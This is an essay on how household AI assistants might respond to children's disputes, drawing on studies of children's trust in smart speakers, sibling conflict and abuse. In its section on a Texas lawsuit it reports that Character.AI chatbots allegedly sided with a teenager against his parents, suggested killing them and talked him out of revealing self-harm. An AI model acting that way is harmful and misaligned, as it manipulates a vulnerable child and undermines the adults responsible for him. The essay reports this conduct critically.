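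Telling a child that people programmed a smart speaker may not change the child's mind. Of the 16 children in the study who got a definition of "programmed", 13 thought the machines could go against their programming, compared with about half of the others. But the researchers gave the definition mainly to children who seemed confused, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Smart, but not always right

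Children can think a smart speaker is clever without believing everything it says. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) draws on questionnaires from 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11 and group interviews with 28 children aged 6 to 11. Although 79% said Alexa was smart, only 35% said it always gave correct information. The oldest children were the most likely to call it smart, even though they knew it made mistakes. In the interviews, children generally considered smart speakers more intelligent than children but less intelligent than scientists, though one boy said Alexa might not be smarter than he was.

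Most of the children who filled in the questionnaire trusted their speaker less than a friend. But among the 8-year-olds, who are Ana's age, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and 13% trusted it more. No children as young as Ben filled in the questionnaire. "Trust" could also have meant several things to the children who answered. Some who told the speaker secrets said that a friend might repeat them. That concern has nothing to do with whether the speaker gives good advice.

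Children can mean different things by "trustworthy." In a newer study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 built their own language-model chatbots. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because the chatbots worked as intended. By that standard, Ana could call an AI judge trustworthy because it always gives a verdict, even if its verdicts are bad.

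*Living in a digital ecology* (2025) reports that 3- and 4-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots based on how accurate they had been, but generally trusted people even after those people had been wrong. Other experiments suggest that children are less forgiving of people. Preschoolers preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent human, according to The New Daily's *Little kids trust know-all robots more than incompetent humans* (2023). In a study described by PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children who had seen a reliable robot tended to blame mistakes on the human.

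Children may be less likely to defer to a machine when it contradicts someone they know well. In iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers*, Chinese children aged 5 to 8 heard their teacher and a voice assistant disagree about facts such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. They overwhelmingly believed the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. Parents would presumably have a similar advantage, though an 8-year-old sister might not.

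Skepticism also seems to grow during the school years. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* found that older children trusted robots less than younger children and adults did, and became even more skeptical after the robots made errors. But a teenager who has found a chatbot useful for schoolwork may readily defer to it. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, one participant imagined being unsure about a question and choosing B while the chatbot gave D, and said, "I'll definitely believe it."

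This evidence is hard to apply to quarrels. A child can learn that a speaker is unreliable by catching its mistakes about songs or animals, but when an AI decides who gets the tablet, there may be no agreed answer to check. Ana may decide the AI is accurate whenever it sides with her, and Ben may keep trusting it because it was right about whales.

### Three robots and an easy question

What children say about machines may not predict what they do when a machine contradicts them. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested what they do, using a task in which the correct answer was plain to see. Participants saw one line beside three others on a screen and had to say which of the three was the same length. The task came from Solomon Asch, who used it in the 1950s to show that adults will repeat an obviously wrong answer after hearing a group agree on it.

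Forty-three children aged 7 to 9 took part. About half did the task alone, and the rest sat at a table with three Nao robots that answered before them. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots gave the same wrong answer. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the child for a second and a half.

The children with robots made more mistakes than children working alone in the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, but not in the rounds where the robots were right, which is good evidence that the robots influenced them. In those 12 rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched it about half the time, because two of the three lines were wrong in each round. Adults in a similar experiment went along with three people but not with three robots.

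The study is weak evidence that Ben will obey one speaker on a shelf. The children faced a unanimous group of robots with bodies and eyes, and in Asch's work with adults, conformity dropped sharply when even one member of the group disagreed. At home, Ben may hear Ana disagree with the speaker. The study also had no comparison group of children sitting with other children, so it can't show whether robots influence children more or less than playmates do.

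Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who had put the robots there. They add that this would still be social pressure, since robots usually belong to somebody. A household speaker usually belongs to somebody too. If Ben's mother says "Ask Alexa and do what it tells you," he is obeying her as well as the speaker when he follows its answer.

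Children can also conform without believing. Asch's task measures whether people go along in public with an answer they can see is wrong. Ben might say "OK" to the speaker's ruling and still be just as sure it was unfair. The quarrel would appear to be over, and a parent listening from the kitchen would have no reason to come in.

### Trust on facts and trust on fairness

Children take some questions to a person rather than a machine. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) tested children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8, with 80 children in each of two studies. In the first, the children heard a voice assistant and a person answer different kinds of question. In the second, they chose which of the two to ask. Older children were more likely than younger ones to ask the assistant for facts and the person for personal information, such as details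 about the experimenter, whom the person was said to know. Having a voice assistant at home did not affect their choice.

If this carries over to quarrels, Ana would be more likely than Ben to trust the speaker about the rules of chess and less likely to trust it about what Ben had promised her. Ben might not see much difference between the two questions. Neither question is about fairness, though, and a child who knows that a speaker can't tell her what an experimenter likes might still think it can tell her who deserves the next turn, because it has information about so many other children.

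*The Minds That Matter* compares a factual task with a social one. Children chose between robots with different mental capacities, including a "Mind" robot presented as smarter and a "Heart" robot presented as more feeling. On the factual task, children favored the Mind robot from about age 7½, and the preference grew stronger with age. On the social task, they chose the two equally often. Because the choice was between robots, the result doesn't show how many children would rather have asked a person.

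Children's deference may also depend on whether a dispute concerns a rule or a moral question. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* found that preschoolers judged humans' and robots' involvement similarly in decisions about following a convention. In moral scenarios about whom to save, they rated saving a badly behaved human as more appropriate than saving a badly behaved robot. Children may therefore accept a robot as someone who follows the rules of a game while giving humans more moral weight. The researchers call the contrast suggestive, and the study did not test whether children would take moral advice from a human or a robot.

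No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model's moral advice changes children's minds. The evidence that such advice influences adults is fairly clear. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it gave a reason. Earlier research had found that such advice influences people about as much as advice from a human. The paper concludes that people are open to advice because of the dilemma itself, not because the chatbot argues well.

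Ana's quarrel with Ben is far less serious than those dilemmas, but she too may want somebody to end the uncertainty. If children respond as adults did, an AI that says "Ben's turn" without giving reasons would be no less influential, only harder to argue with. The same paper notes that developers could train chatbots to decline to give moral advice, which would remove the influence but lead to the refusals described earlier.

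### Whether children would stop bargaining

The dependence argument applies even if the AI rules well. If it gave Ana and Ben sensible rulings every evening for a year, they might never learn to make an offer, hear a refusal and come back with a better one. Piaget expected children to learn these skills from each other. Hill (2022), in *Voice assistants could 'hinder children's social and cognitive development'*, reports a broader version of this worry. Hill quotes the researcher Anmol Arora, who lists "impeding social development" among the effects of voice assistants on children. The article presents long-term effects on empathy and critical thinking as possible.

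The usual reply is that children know a machine from a person and behave accordingly. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021) by studying whether children pick up conversational habits from agents. They taught children aged 5 to 10, from 22 families, to say "bungo" when an agent spoke too slowly. The children learned the word quickly and used it readily with agents. Then a parent and a researcher each slowed down their speech. Most children used the word with their parent, largely as a joke about acting like a robot, but only 18% used it with the researcher, according to The Loh Down on Science. Many waited for the researcher to finish (University of Washington, *Do Alexa and Siri make kids bossier?*, 2021).

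This is good evidence that children don't blindly repeat to a stranger what they learned from a machine. It is less reassuring about Ben, because Ana is much more like a parent than a stranger. The children did use the word playfully at home, and a habit between siblings can start that way. According to GeekWire, Hiniker says assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

The experiment looked for a new habit in conversations with people, whereas a child who depends on the AI loses practice at an old one. Ana could be polite to her teacher, never order people about as she would a smart speaker, and still not know how to strike a deal with her brother.

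How much practice children lose at resolving quarrels depends on which ones they take to the AI. If they have ten a day and take two to the AI, they still handle eight alone. But those two may be the ones in which neither child would give in, where learning to compromise would have helped most. A coin toss can replace bargaining just as a ruling does. Mediation replaces less of it because the children still have to come up with the solution, though they may come to rely on the AI to make them listen to each other.

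A machine could also leave children with a useful habit, since what they learn from it depends on what it has them practice. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Talk with Superhero Zip*, gave ten pairs of siblings aged 5 to 10 a voice app that taught them to encourage and calm themselves by talking to themselves. After five sessions over a week, some families described using the technique away from the app. In one family, whichever sibling was calm would tell the upset one to "use your self-talk." One child imagined using it to stay calm during a sister's turn. The study had no comparison group and covered only a week of use, so it can't show that the habit lasted.

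Nobody seems to have followed siblings long enough to find out whether an AI that settles their quarrels makes them worse at settling their own. The Google Home logs described earlier covered more than a year per family, but they recorded commands rather than bargaining. Madeline Reinecke, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the Scottish study, told Live Science (*Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings*) that researchers have had little time to track effects on children's development. She also thought that overestimating a smart speaker was probably "relatively harmless". Vollmer said in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) that robots' influence on childhood development was not really known.

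A useful study would randomly assign families to an assistant that gives rulings, one that asks the children for a plan, or one that only runs timers. After a year, researchers would switch the assistants off and watch the siblings negotiate. Smith and Ross used a similar final test after training parents to mediate. The researchers would look at whether the children could still reach an agreement and whether the younger one benefited from it.

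### Judges, robots and friends

Companies can't control how much a child believes an assistant, but they choose many of the cues the child goes by, including the assistant's character. Kids Court gave Alexa a judge's name, a gavel and the power to order a handstand. A judge persona plausibly makes a ruling feel more final, at least to a child old enough to know what a judge does, but there seems to be no experiment comparing it with a plain voice. Silly orders like the handstand probably made the rulings feel less final.

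Some children are willing to give a smart speaker power over them. When Andries and Robertson asked how Alexa should respond to rudeness, one 8-year-old thought it "should have the power to ground you", and another wanted it to have a naughty corner. These answers were only about rudeness to Alexa, and the children may have been joking. Still, a product that announces penalties would build on an idea that children already find easy to imagine.

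Making the AI a caring friend instead of a judge may not reduce its influence, because a child could accept a friend's ruling to avoid disappointing it. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that adults' trust in an AI's moral recommendations depends on how it communicates, not simply on whether it acts friendly or logical. For a dispute over a tablet, a plain assistant that neither acts as a judge nor expresses disappointment seems the safer choice.

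### Sounding sure and admitting doubt

A confident tone is especially risky with young children. *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, by Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, describes an experiment by Tenney and colleagues (2011) in which 5- and 6-year-olds and adults heard conflicting information from a confident person and a cautious one. Both age groups first believed the confident person. When they learned that this person had been wrong before, the adults switched to the cautious one but the children didn't. A young child could therefore go on believing an AI that sounds certain after its mistakes have made a parent doubt it.

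Children may choose that tone themselves. The chatbot-building tool that Ozturk and colleagues used had a confidence setting, which ranged from phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." to "The answer is..." Children aged 10 to 13 set it higher than teenagers aged 14 to 18 did, though the groups were small (24 and 15). A separate setting controlled whether the chatbot backed down when the user disagreed. This setting would need particular care in a quarrel, because an AI that always backed down would reward the more persistent child, while one that never did would reject Ben's correction.

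Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted wrong answers less often when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. But young children may prefer a machine that sounds sure. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues had 124 children aged 5 to 12 choose the better of two smart speakers. Asked how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, one speaker gave an exact number in the hundreds of trillions, and the other said it was impossible to answer precisely. Younger children more often picked the exact number. Most children preferred the honest speaker from about age 8 for questions about the future, but not consistently until age 10 for questions about uncountable numbers.

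When the question did have an answer, such as the number of keys on a piano, less than a quarter of the time children chose the speaker that said it didn't know. To Ana and Ben, "Who had the tablet first?" is that kind of question, because both think they know the answer. If the AI says only "I don't know," they may decide it is a bad speaker and look for a better one. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* similarly reports that answering "I don't know" to questions about Santa or unicorns makes assistants seem less trustworthy to children.

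The AI should therefore add its reason, such as that it can't see the room, which is a narrower claim than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. When the AI gets something wrong, it should apologize, but if it then repeats the mistake, the apology may lead children to keep trusting it when they shouldn't. In the study of school-age children's skepticism, older children kept trusting a robot for longer if it apologized for its mistake.

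### Asking the children first

In the robot experiment, the children always answered last. An AI can reverse that order by asking Ana and Ben what each thinks is fair before it offers any view. They then have their own ideas to compare with its answer, and they get some of the practice in settling disputes that they would miss if it gave a ruling instead. But a child who has stated a position in front of a sibling may defend it harder.

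Fu and colleagues tried something like this at home with an app that often told siblings to discuss a question before answering it. Five of the ten pairs regularly conferred in whispers and then raised their voices to answer the device, and older children often explained the question to younger ones. But some siblings argued over who would answer, and one parent said that competing to talk first got in the way of what might have been a good discussion. Parents in six of the families joined in at least occasionally, and the children's answers were better when they did.

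Those siblings were discussing a superhero story, so Ana and Ben would probably whisper less and argue more. The AI could reduce the race to speak by naming who goes first, which should usually be Ben, since he may otherwise repeat whatever Ana says. It could ask, "Ben, what do you think would be fair? Then Ana." If he says "Me first, then her," and Ana says that's fine as long as she gets 20 minutes for homework, the AI can set the timer without giving an opinion.

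## When the dispute is with a parent

The AI can ask Ana and Ben what each of them thinks is fair because both are in the room and neither is in charge of the other. It can't do the same when a boy says his mother sent him to bed while his sister stayed up. His mother isn't part of the conversation, she has already decided, and she can enforce her decision. If the AI only tells him to ask her, her decision stands and he learns nothing about whether he has a point. He will probably conclude that the AI agrees with her.

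When a child disputes a bedtime, the AI may be right to defer to the parent, because setting bedtimes is a parent's job. But deferring for that reason is siding with the parent, so a company that defends the reply this way shouldn't describe it as neutral.

How well deferring to the parent works also depends on the complaint. A child who dislikes a rule can ask about it at breakfast, but a punishment is harder to question. If a father takes away a boy's bike because of a lamp that his sister broke, and the AI sends the boy straight back to protest, the father may hear only more defiance. Deferring helps least when a girl thinks her mother prefers her brother, because her mother's judgment is what she doubts.

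### What children think parents may decide

Children accept a parent's authority over some matters more than others. Social domain theory, developed by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and extended by Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, explains this by sorting rules according to what they protect. Moral rules protect other people from harm and unfairness. Conventional rules, such as table manners, keep a group running smoothly, and the group or its leaders can change them. Safety rules protect the child from harm. Personal matters, such as the child's choice of friends or music, mainly affect the child, so the child may see no need for a rule.

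Children make some of these distinctions early. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds judge hitting to be wrong even if parents or teachers allow it, but children think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. In *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning*, Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues (2019) asked 87 children and teenagers about rule-breaking that an authority figure had allowed. At every age, participants were less accepting of it when the rule was a moral one.

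In Marie Tisak's interviews in the 1980s, primary school children gave parents more say over stealing than over a child's choice of friends. Smetana interviewed families with children in grades 5 to 12 and found that parents and children mostly agreed about moral and conventional rules, but the children considered more personal matters their own to decide than their parents did. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* describes the personal domain as widening from late primary school to high school. The table gives the general pattern, which varies between families.

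| Matter | Example | Whether children accept a parent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Hitting, stealing | Yes, from preschool through the teens, but a parent can't make hitting right |
| Conventional | Chores, table manners | Mostly yes, through the teens |
| Safety | Seat belts, medicine | Mostly yes, though teenagers question more of these rules |
| Personal | Friends, music | Partly in primary school, and less from about age 10 |

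People sort the same matter differently, which is a problem for an AI built to follow this table by backing parents on safety and children on personal matters. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticizes Turiel's theory on these grounds, using the example of abortion, which some people consider a private decision and others a moral wrong. Similarly, a girl may think her clothes are her own business while her parents think they are a matter of religious duty. An AI that tells her "That's your choice" takes her side, and it may not have detected that she and her parents disagree about whether the choice is personal.

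Many household rules also belong in more than one row. Bedtime protects a child's health, keeps the evening orderly and takes up time the child would like to control. If a sister stays up later, bedtime also raises a question of fairness. A mother who answers "You need your sleep" may be right about health and still not have addressed her son's complaint about unequal treatment.

### Complaints of favoritism

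A child's feeling that a parent prefers a sibling is weak evidence that the parent does. *They always disfavor me!* surveyed 201 pairs of siblings in Germany, mostly teenagers, and found that the two siblings in a pair agreed little about their relationship or how their mother treated them. Earlier research it cites suggests that younger siblings compare themselves more with their brothers and sisters, even though they tend to get more affection. An AI that always believed younger children who felt less loved would therefore often be wrong.

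Replying "Your mom loves you both the same" would be no better, because the AI doesn't know that and the child may have noticed something real. The paper also distinguishes unequal treatment that children see as unfair from unequal treatment they see as suiting different needs. A parent who spends an extra hour helping one child with reading difficulties isn't necessarily favoring that child, but the other child may not know why the parent is doing it.

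The AI can ask what happened today that made the child feel this way. "She always likes him more" is nearly impossible for a parent to answer and invites a denial, but the mother can explain or put right a specific complaint such as "You helped him with his project and I wanted help too."

### Supporting the parent's rule

Parents are responsible for the child and usually know things the child has left out. An AI that hears only the child's side is poorly placed to overrule them, especially if it tends to agree with whoever is talking to it.

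Complaining about rules is also an ordinary part of childhood. *Flirting with resistance* (Kuczynski, Pitman and Twigger, 2019) used diaries and interviews with 40 children aged 9 to 13 and found a wide range of strategies for resisting parents. In *Deconstructing noncompliance*, a study of families from a clinical sample, mothers accepted routine refusing, ignoring, negotiating and delaying as normal. Complaining to a smart speaker may be another way to delay, so a complaint is weak evidence that the rule is bad.

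Rules also don't seem to harm the relationship by themselves. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* found that how much rule-setting teenagers perceived at 13 was not significantly related to how warm they found their parents at 15. It also found no evidence that rule-setting made them feel more overcontrolled over time. But the study measured rule-setting separately from psychological control, so these findings don't justify every rule, and parents who control their children through guilt may still do harm.

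On this view, the AI should support reasonable rules and never campaign against them. It can tell a boy once that he could ask for a later bedtime, but raising the subject again when he hasn't mentioned it, or listing his mother's other unfair decisions, would be campaigning.

### The child's right to be heard

The opposing view starts from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide their children in a way that fits the children's evolving capacities. Together, the articles support parental authority that decreases as children grow up.

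The convention binds governments, not smart speakers or their makers, and the United States has never ratified it. Article 12 also gives children a right to be heard, which doesn't guarantee the outcome they want, such as a later bedtime. Still, the convention is a widely accepted statement of what adults owe children, and an AI that cuts off every complaint with "Listen to your parents" does poorly by that standard.

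*Social Norms and Family Child Labor*, a review of research on children who work for their families, reports that some parents opposed giving children a part in decisions because it conflicted with obedience and respect for elders. A company that sells its AI worldwide will have customers who feel this way. But obedience can't be the only standard, because a child whose work is harmful, for example, may need someone to listen.

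The two views conflict less than they seem to, because listening to a child can strengthen a parent's authority. *Parenting Styles and Parent–Adolescent Relationships* found that teenagers were more likely to see their parents' authority as legitimate if the parents were authoritative (firm, but responsive and willing to explain). The researchers think the explanations help because teenagers start to obey when they see a reason, rather than just complying. The study can't show that explaining causes the respect, since an easygoing teenager may also make it easier for parents to be patient. But it gives no reason to think that a child who asks "Why?" weakens a parent's authority.

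The views do conflict when a rule looks plainly unfair. Suppose a 10-year-old girl says her younger brother stays up later because he is a boy. An AI that calls this fair to keep the peace tells her something false, and she may believe it. It could say, "If that's the only reason, it doesn't sound fair to me. There might be another reason, so you could ask." This answer is honest about the rule as she describes it, allows that she may have it wrong, and doesn't suggest that she ignore her bedtime.

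### The Texas lawsuit

A Texas lawsuit concerns a chatbot that allegedly sided with a child against his parents. On December 9, 2024, two families sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, along with its founders and Google. In the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), one family says that their son, J.F., downloaded the app at 15 without their knowledge. They allowed him two hours of free screen time a day, and they allege that a character suggested killing his parents was a reasonable response to such limits. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) describes the message as expressing sympathy with children who murder their parents.

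The milder replies in the complaint are more useful for judging household AI, because an assistant could easily give similar ones at bedtime. J.F. wrote that his parents were overprotective "to a degree", and a character corrected him with "way too protective and won't let you grow up". When his mother said the rules were for everyone, another character told him she was being strict "for no reason". His mother once forgot to buy him a pencil sharpener, and a character treated this as part of a pattern of neglect. The family also alleges that a character talked him out of showing his parents that he had been hurting himself.

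In several of these exchanges, the character added a fault or a motive that J.F. hadn't mentioned. A company can test for this by giving its AI a child's complaint and checking whether the reply accuses the parent of anything the child didn't.

No trial has tested these allegations. The screenshots are better evidence of what the characters wrote than of how the messages affected J.F., whose family says the app made him violent and withdrawn. His parents could recover only a fraction of the chats, and their lawyers chose which ones to show. The replies also varied, and one character asked him not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline. J.F. was a teenager using a companion app in private, so the case is weak evidence of how an 8-year-old would respond to a speaker in the kitchen.

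A dispute over arbitration slowed the case at first. In October 2025, a judge let one child's claims go ahead in court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause didn't cover them (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). On January 6, 2026, both sides asked the court to pause the case because they had reached a settlement (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026). The terms were not immediately available (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

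By then Character.AI had changed its product. In the fall of 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, Duffy reports. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On December 2 it announced a buyer, which will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

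If a company ends open conversation for minors, its chatbot can't turn them against their parents, but it also can't help them talk to their parents. A company that sells an assistant for young children to talk to has to make the conversations safe instead.

### When a parent borrows the AI's authority

Parents enlist the device too. Garg and Sengupta found that some parents had a Google Home speaker repeat their instructions because the children obeyed when the words came from the device. In *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface*, Mascheroni (2024) discusses a different study, *Parenting with Alexa*, and describes setting an alarm on the speaker to enforce bedtime as more deceitful than using the speaker as a neutral third party.

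A bedtime alarm deceives a child if he thinks the smart speaker decided when he should go to bed. He is then obeying an authority that doesn't exist, and he can't ask it to reconsider. If he knows that his mother set the alarm, it is no worse than a kitchen timer. The AI can prevent the deception by saying, "Your mom asked me to tell you it's bedtime." Some parents will find that less effective, because their child obeyed only when the message seemed to come from the machine.

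A parent may ask a household AI to argue their side. A father might say, "Tell him that kids who stay up past eight get sick." The AI shouldn't repeat that, but it could offer to tell the boy that sleep helps him stay healthy and that his father wants him in bed. If a mother says, "Tell her she's being unreasonable," the AI can pass on the rule without adding its own judgment of the girl.

### Two adults who disagree

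The AI may also have to respond when two parents disagree in front of their children, for example about whether dessert comes before homework. It can answer a factual question, such as how much sugar is in the dessert. But if it rules that the father is right, the children learn that it can overrule their mother, and they may well cite it the next time they disagree with her.

One parent may already suspect the device of taking sides. Mascheroni interviewed 20 Italian families, nine of which owned and used a smart speaker. A divorced mother, whose son used an Echo at his father's home, felt that Alexa always took her husband's side and said, "she probably hated me!" She was reacting, jokingly or half-seriously, to the speaker's failure to understand her, not to its judgment in any dispute between the parents. Fathers in the study also tended to manage the accounts and the smart home controls.

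Whoever manages the account can have an advantage with a newer assistant. If the father has entered a bedtime of nine and the mother says eight, an AI that follows its settings sides with him. It could instead say, "The bedtime I have is nine, but you two seem to disagree. Which one should I use?" If possible, it should ask the adults this when the children aren't listening. Nobody seems to have studied what happens when couples ask a household AI to take sides in front of their children.

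### "My sister gets to stay up"

Suppose Sam, who is 8, has to be in bed at 8:00, while his sister Ruth, who is 12, goes to bed at 9:00. Both get up at 6:30. At 8:05, Sam tells the smart speaker in his room that his earlier bedtime is unfair.

The AI could side with Sam: "You're right, you should both have the same bedtime." Sam would be pleased, but the AI doesn't know why the bedtimes differ, and his mother would have to argue with the AI as well as with him. He may also be wrong, since the family may let every child stay up until nine once they turn 12. And if the AI keeps taking his side, his mother can remove the speaker. One mother in Mascheroni's study hid hers in a drawer, partly because of daily fights with her son over the music.

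If the AI sides with Sam's mother by saying "Your bedtime is earlier because you need more sleep," it may have invented her reason, though siding with her is safer and might get him to sleep sooner. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommends 9 to 12 hours for children aged 6 to 12. Sam gets up to 10½ hours and Ruth up to 9½, so both are within the range, and Sam would still be within it if he went to bed at nine. The AI doesn't know why his mother set the earlier bedtime. She may have noticed that he is miserable after a late night, or she may want a quiet hour, and either could be a good reason.

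Helping Sam put his case to his mother avoids both mistakes. The AI could say, "It's hard to go to bed when Ruth is still up. Eight is still your bedtime tonight. Do you want to ask your mom about it tomorrow?" This keeps the rule in force without calling it fair or unfair. The AI should say little more that night, because a long talk about bedtime would let Sam stay up later.

The next afternoon, the AI could ask Sam what he wants to know and what he would like instead. It might suggest that he find out when Ruth went to bed at his age. If it was eight, he has learned that the rule is about age, but if it was nine, he has a much better argument than "It's not fair." He might then ask to read in bed until 8:30 on Fridays, which his mother could try once without giving up the rule. The AI should let him use his own words, since a polished speech from a language model could make his mother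 feel outnumbered.

She may still say no. If she listens and gives a reason, the AI shouldn't help Sam argue the point again every evening. It can tell him to ask again when something changes, such as after his birthday. If she refuses to listen at all, the AI can suggest that he talk to another adult he trusts, such as his father or grandmother. It should suggest this much sooner if Sam seems afraid of her, because the problem may be more serious than bedtime.

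## Quarrels that involve harm, and what the device should tell parents

Children can be afraid of a brother or sister. If Ben gives up the tablet because Ana will hurt him otherwise, a fair schedule won't help him, and asking him to bargain with her could put him at more risk. The AI then has to involve an adult instead of treating the tablet as the problem. But it can't do that every time a child shouts "She hit me!", because ordinary quarrels include some hitting.

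### Ordinary fights and abuse

*Disentangling Sibling Rivalry from Aggression and Abuse* (Tucker, Whitworth and Finkelhor, 2023) separates three things that parents often confuse. Rivalry is competition for parents' attention, favor or resources. Aggression is behavior intended to cause physical or emotional harm. Abuse is one-sided behavior by a more powerful child against a weaker one that causes, or is very likely to cause, serious harm. It usually continues over time, but a single serious attack can also be abuse.

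An adult who suspects abuse should ask whether there is a persistent pattern, whether one child has power over the other, and how serious the harm is or could be. A power imbalance alone isn't enough to count as abuse, since there is one in every quarrel between Ana and Ben, including the one about the fish.

*What Is the Line?* (Tucker, Whitworth and Finkelhor, 2023) acknowledges that there are no universally accepted criteria for when a quarrel becomes harmful. It suggests seven questions, including whether one child consistently wins, whether the behavior has escalated and whether a child feels targeted or afraid. An AI can ask a child about fear, but only someone who has watched the children for months can answer most of the other questions. Even they can be wrong, because parents and siblings often make excuses for the behavior and the harmed child may not recognize it as harm.

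Abuse can also be hard to recognize, because an abused child who hits back may seem to be in a fair fight, and one who has learned to give in may seem cooperative.

*Classification of Sibling of Dynamics* (Tucker, Whitworth and Finkelhor, 2025) matches its advice to the kind of conflict. The first three columns of the table draw on this paper, and the last gives suggested responses for a household AI.

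| Kind of conflict | Typical signs | Advice for parents | Possible AI response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive conflict | Both children listen and compromise | Teach listening and compromise | Mediate or offer a coin toss |
| Mild aggression | Insults, pushing, taking things | Set a "no hitting" rule and supervise more if possible | Tell them to stop, then mediate once both are calm |
| Severe aggression | Punching, kicking, using an object as a weapon | Supervise more and seek professional help | Send for an adult and don't mediate |
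| Abuse | One child terrorizes, humiliates or injures a weaker one | Believe the harmed child and get professional help with a safety plan | Stop mediating and help the child reach a safe adult |

### How many children get hurt

In a US survey of more than 4,000 children that Tucker and colleagues cite, about a third had experienced aggression from a sibling in the past year. About 4% of children report each year that a sibling injured them or threatened them with some sort of weapon. Sibling aggression is most common at about Ana and Ben's ages. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Sibling Aggression & Abuse*, it affects 45% of children aged 2 to 5 and 46% of those aged 6 to 9, and for 20% of children it is chronic. The larger figures include a lot of pushing and grabbing, so they don't mean that nearly half of young children are abused.

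Many children both bully a sibling and are bullied by one. Qing, Ma and Liu (2022), in *Prevalence and Associated Family Factors of Sibling Bullying*, surveyed 6,302 Chinese children and teenagers who lived with a sibling. Over half a year, 7.7% were only victims of sibling bullying, 8.1% were only bullies and 13.2% were both. *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression* gives ranges from several studies, and children who were both are again the largest group, at 13–29%. An AI that expects one bully and one victim will often find that neither child fits. It could also mistake a frightened child's self-defense for bullying, since surveys like these don't show who was defending themselves.

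### When to stop mediating

Mediation can help after mild aggression, once an adult has stopped it. But if the aggression is part of a persistent pattern and one child has more power, mediation "will not work, and could make things worse", according to the University of New Hampshire bulletin for parents. One likely reason is that a mediator asks each child to consider the other's point of view. If Ana has been hurting Ben for months, asking him what she needs implies that he should accommodate her. The bulletin also warns against faulting the victim for being annoying or too sensitive, because that child may conclude that nobody will protect them.

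This warning is expert judgment, not the result of a trial. The experiments that Tucker and Finkelhor reviewed don't show that mediation harms abused children, but they covered only ordinary families, so their good results may not apply to abused children. Stopping the mediation does little harm, since an adult can always restart the conversation about the tablet.

Suppose Ben tells the AI, "She hurts me when Mom goes out." The AI shouldn't restate his claim and ask Ana for her side, as it would in an ordinary quarrel, because Ana may punish him for telling. The University of New Hampshire advises families to believe a child who reports being harmed and adds that children rarely lie about abuse. The earlier arithmetic, which gave a child's accusation very little weight, applied to accusations about who deserved blame or the next turn. Here the AI can take Ben seriously enough to get him help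 without deciding what Ana did.

It could say, "You were right to tell someone. Are you hurt now?" If he is hurt or in danger, it should tell him to go to the nearest safe adult and should help him call 911 or the local equivalent. Otherwise, it can ask which grown-up he feels safe with. In the United States, the Childhelp hotline (1-800-422-4453) takes calls about abuse, and in the UK children can call Childline on 0800 1111. A 5-year-old can't do much with a phone number, so the speaker should be able to place the call or contact an adult the family chose beforehand.

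The AI shouldn't question him about the details, because doing so could distort an account that professionals may need later. If Ana is in the room, even a kind question could expose him, so a short "Let's get a grown-up" is safer.

### When the caregiver is the danger

Alerting a parent about harm between siblings can go badly wrong. The University of New Hampshire lists child maltreatment and violence between partners among the factors associated with sibling harm, so a home where one child harms another is more likely than most to have a dangerous adult in it. That adult may own the account that receives the alert.

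If a child says that a parent is hurting them, the AI shouldn't alert that parent. It also shouldn't assume that the other parent is safe to tell, since they may be frightened too or may pass the message on. It can ask whether the child could talk to another adult, such as a grandmother, a teacher or a school counselor, and offer a helpline, which matters more if the child can't name anyone.

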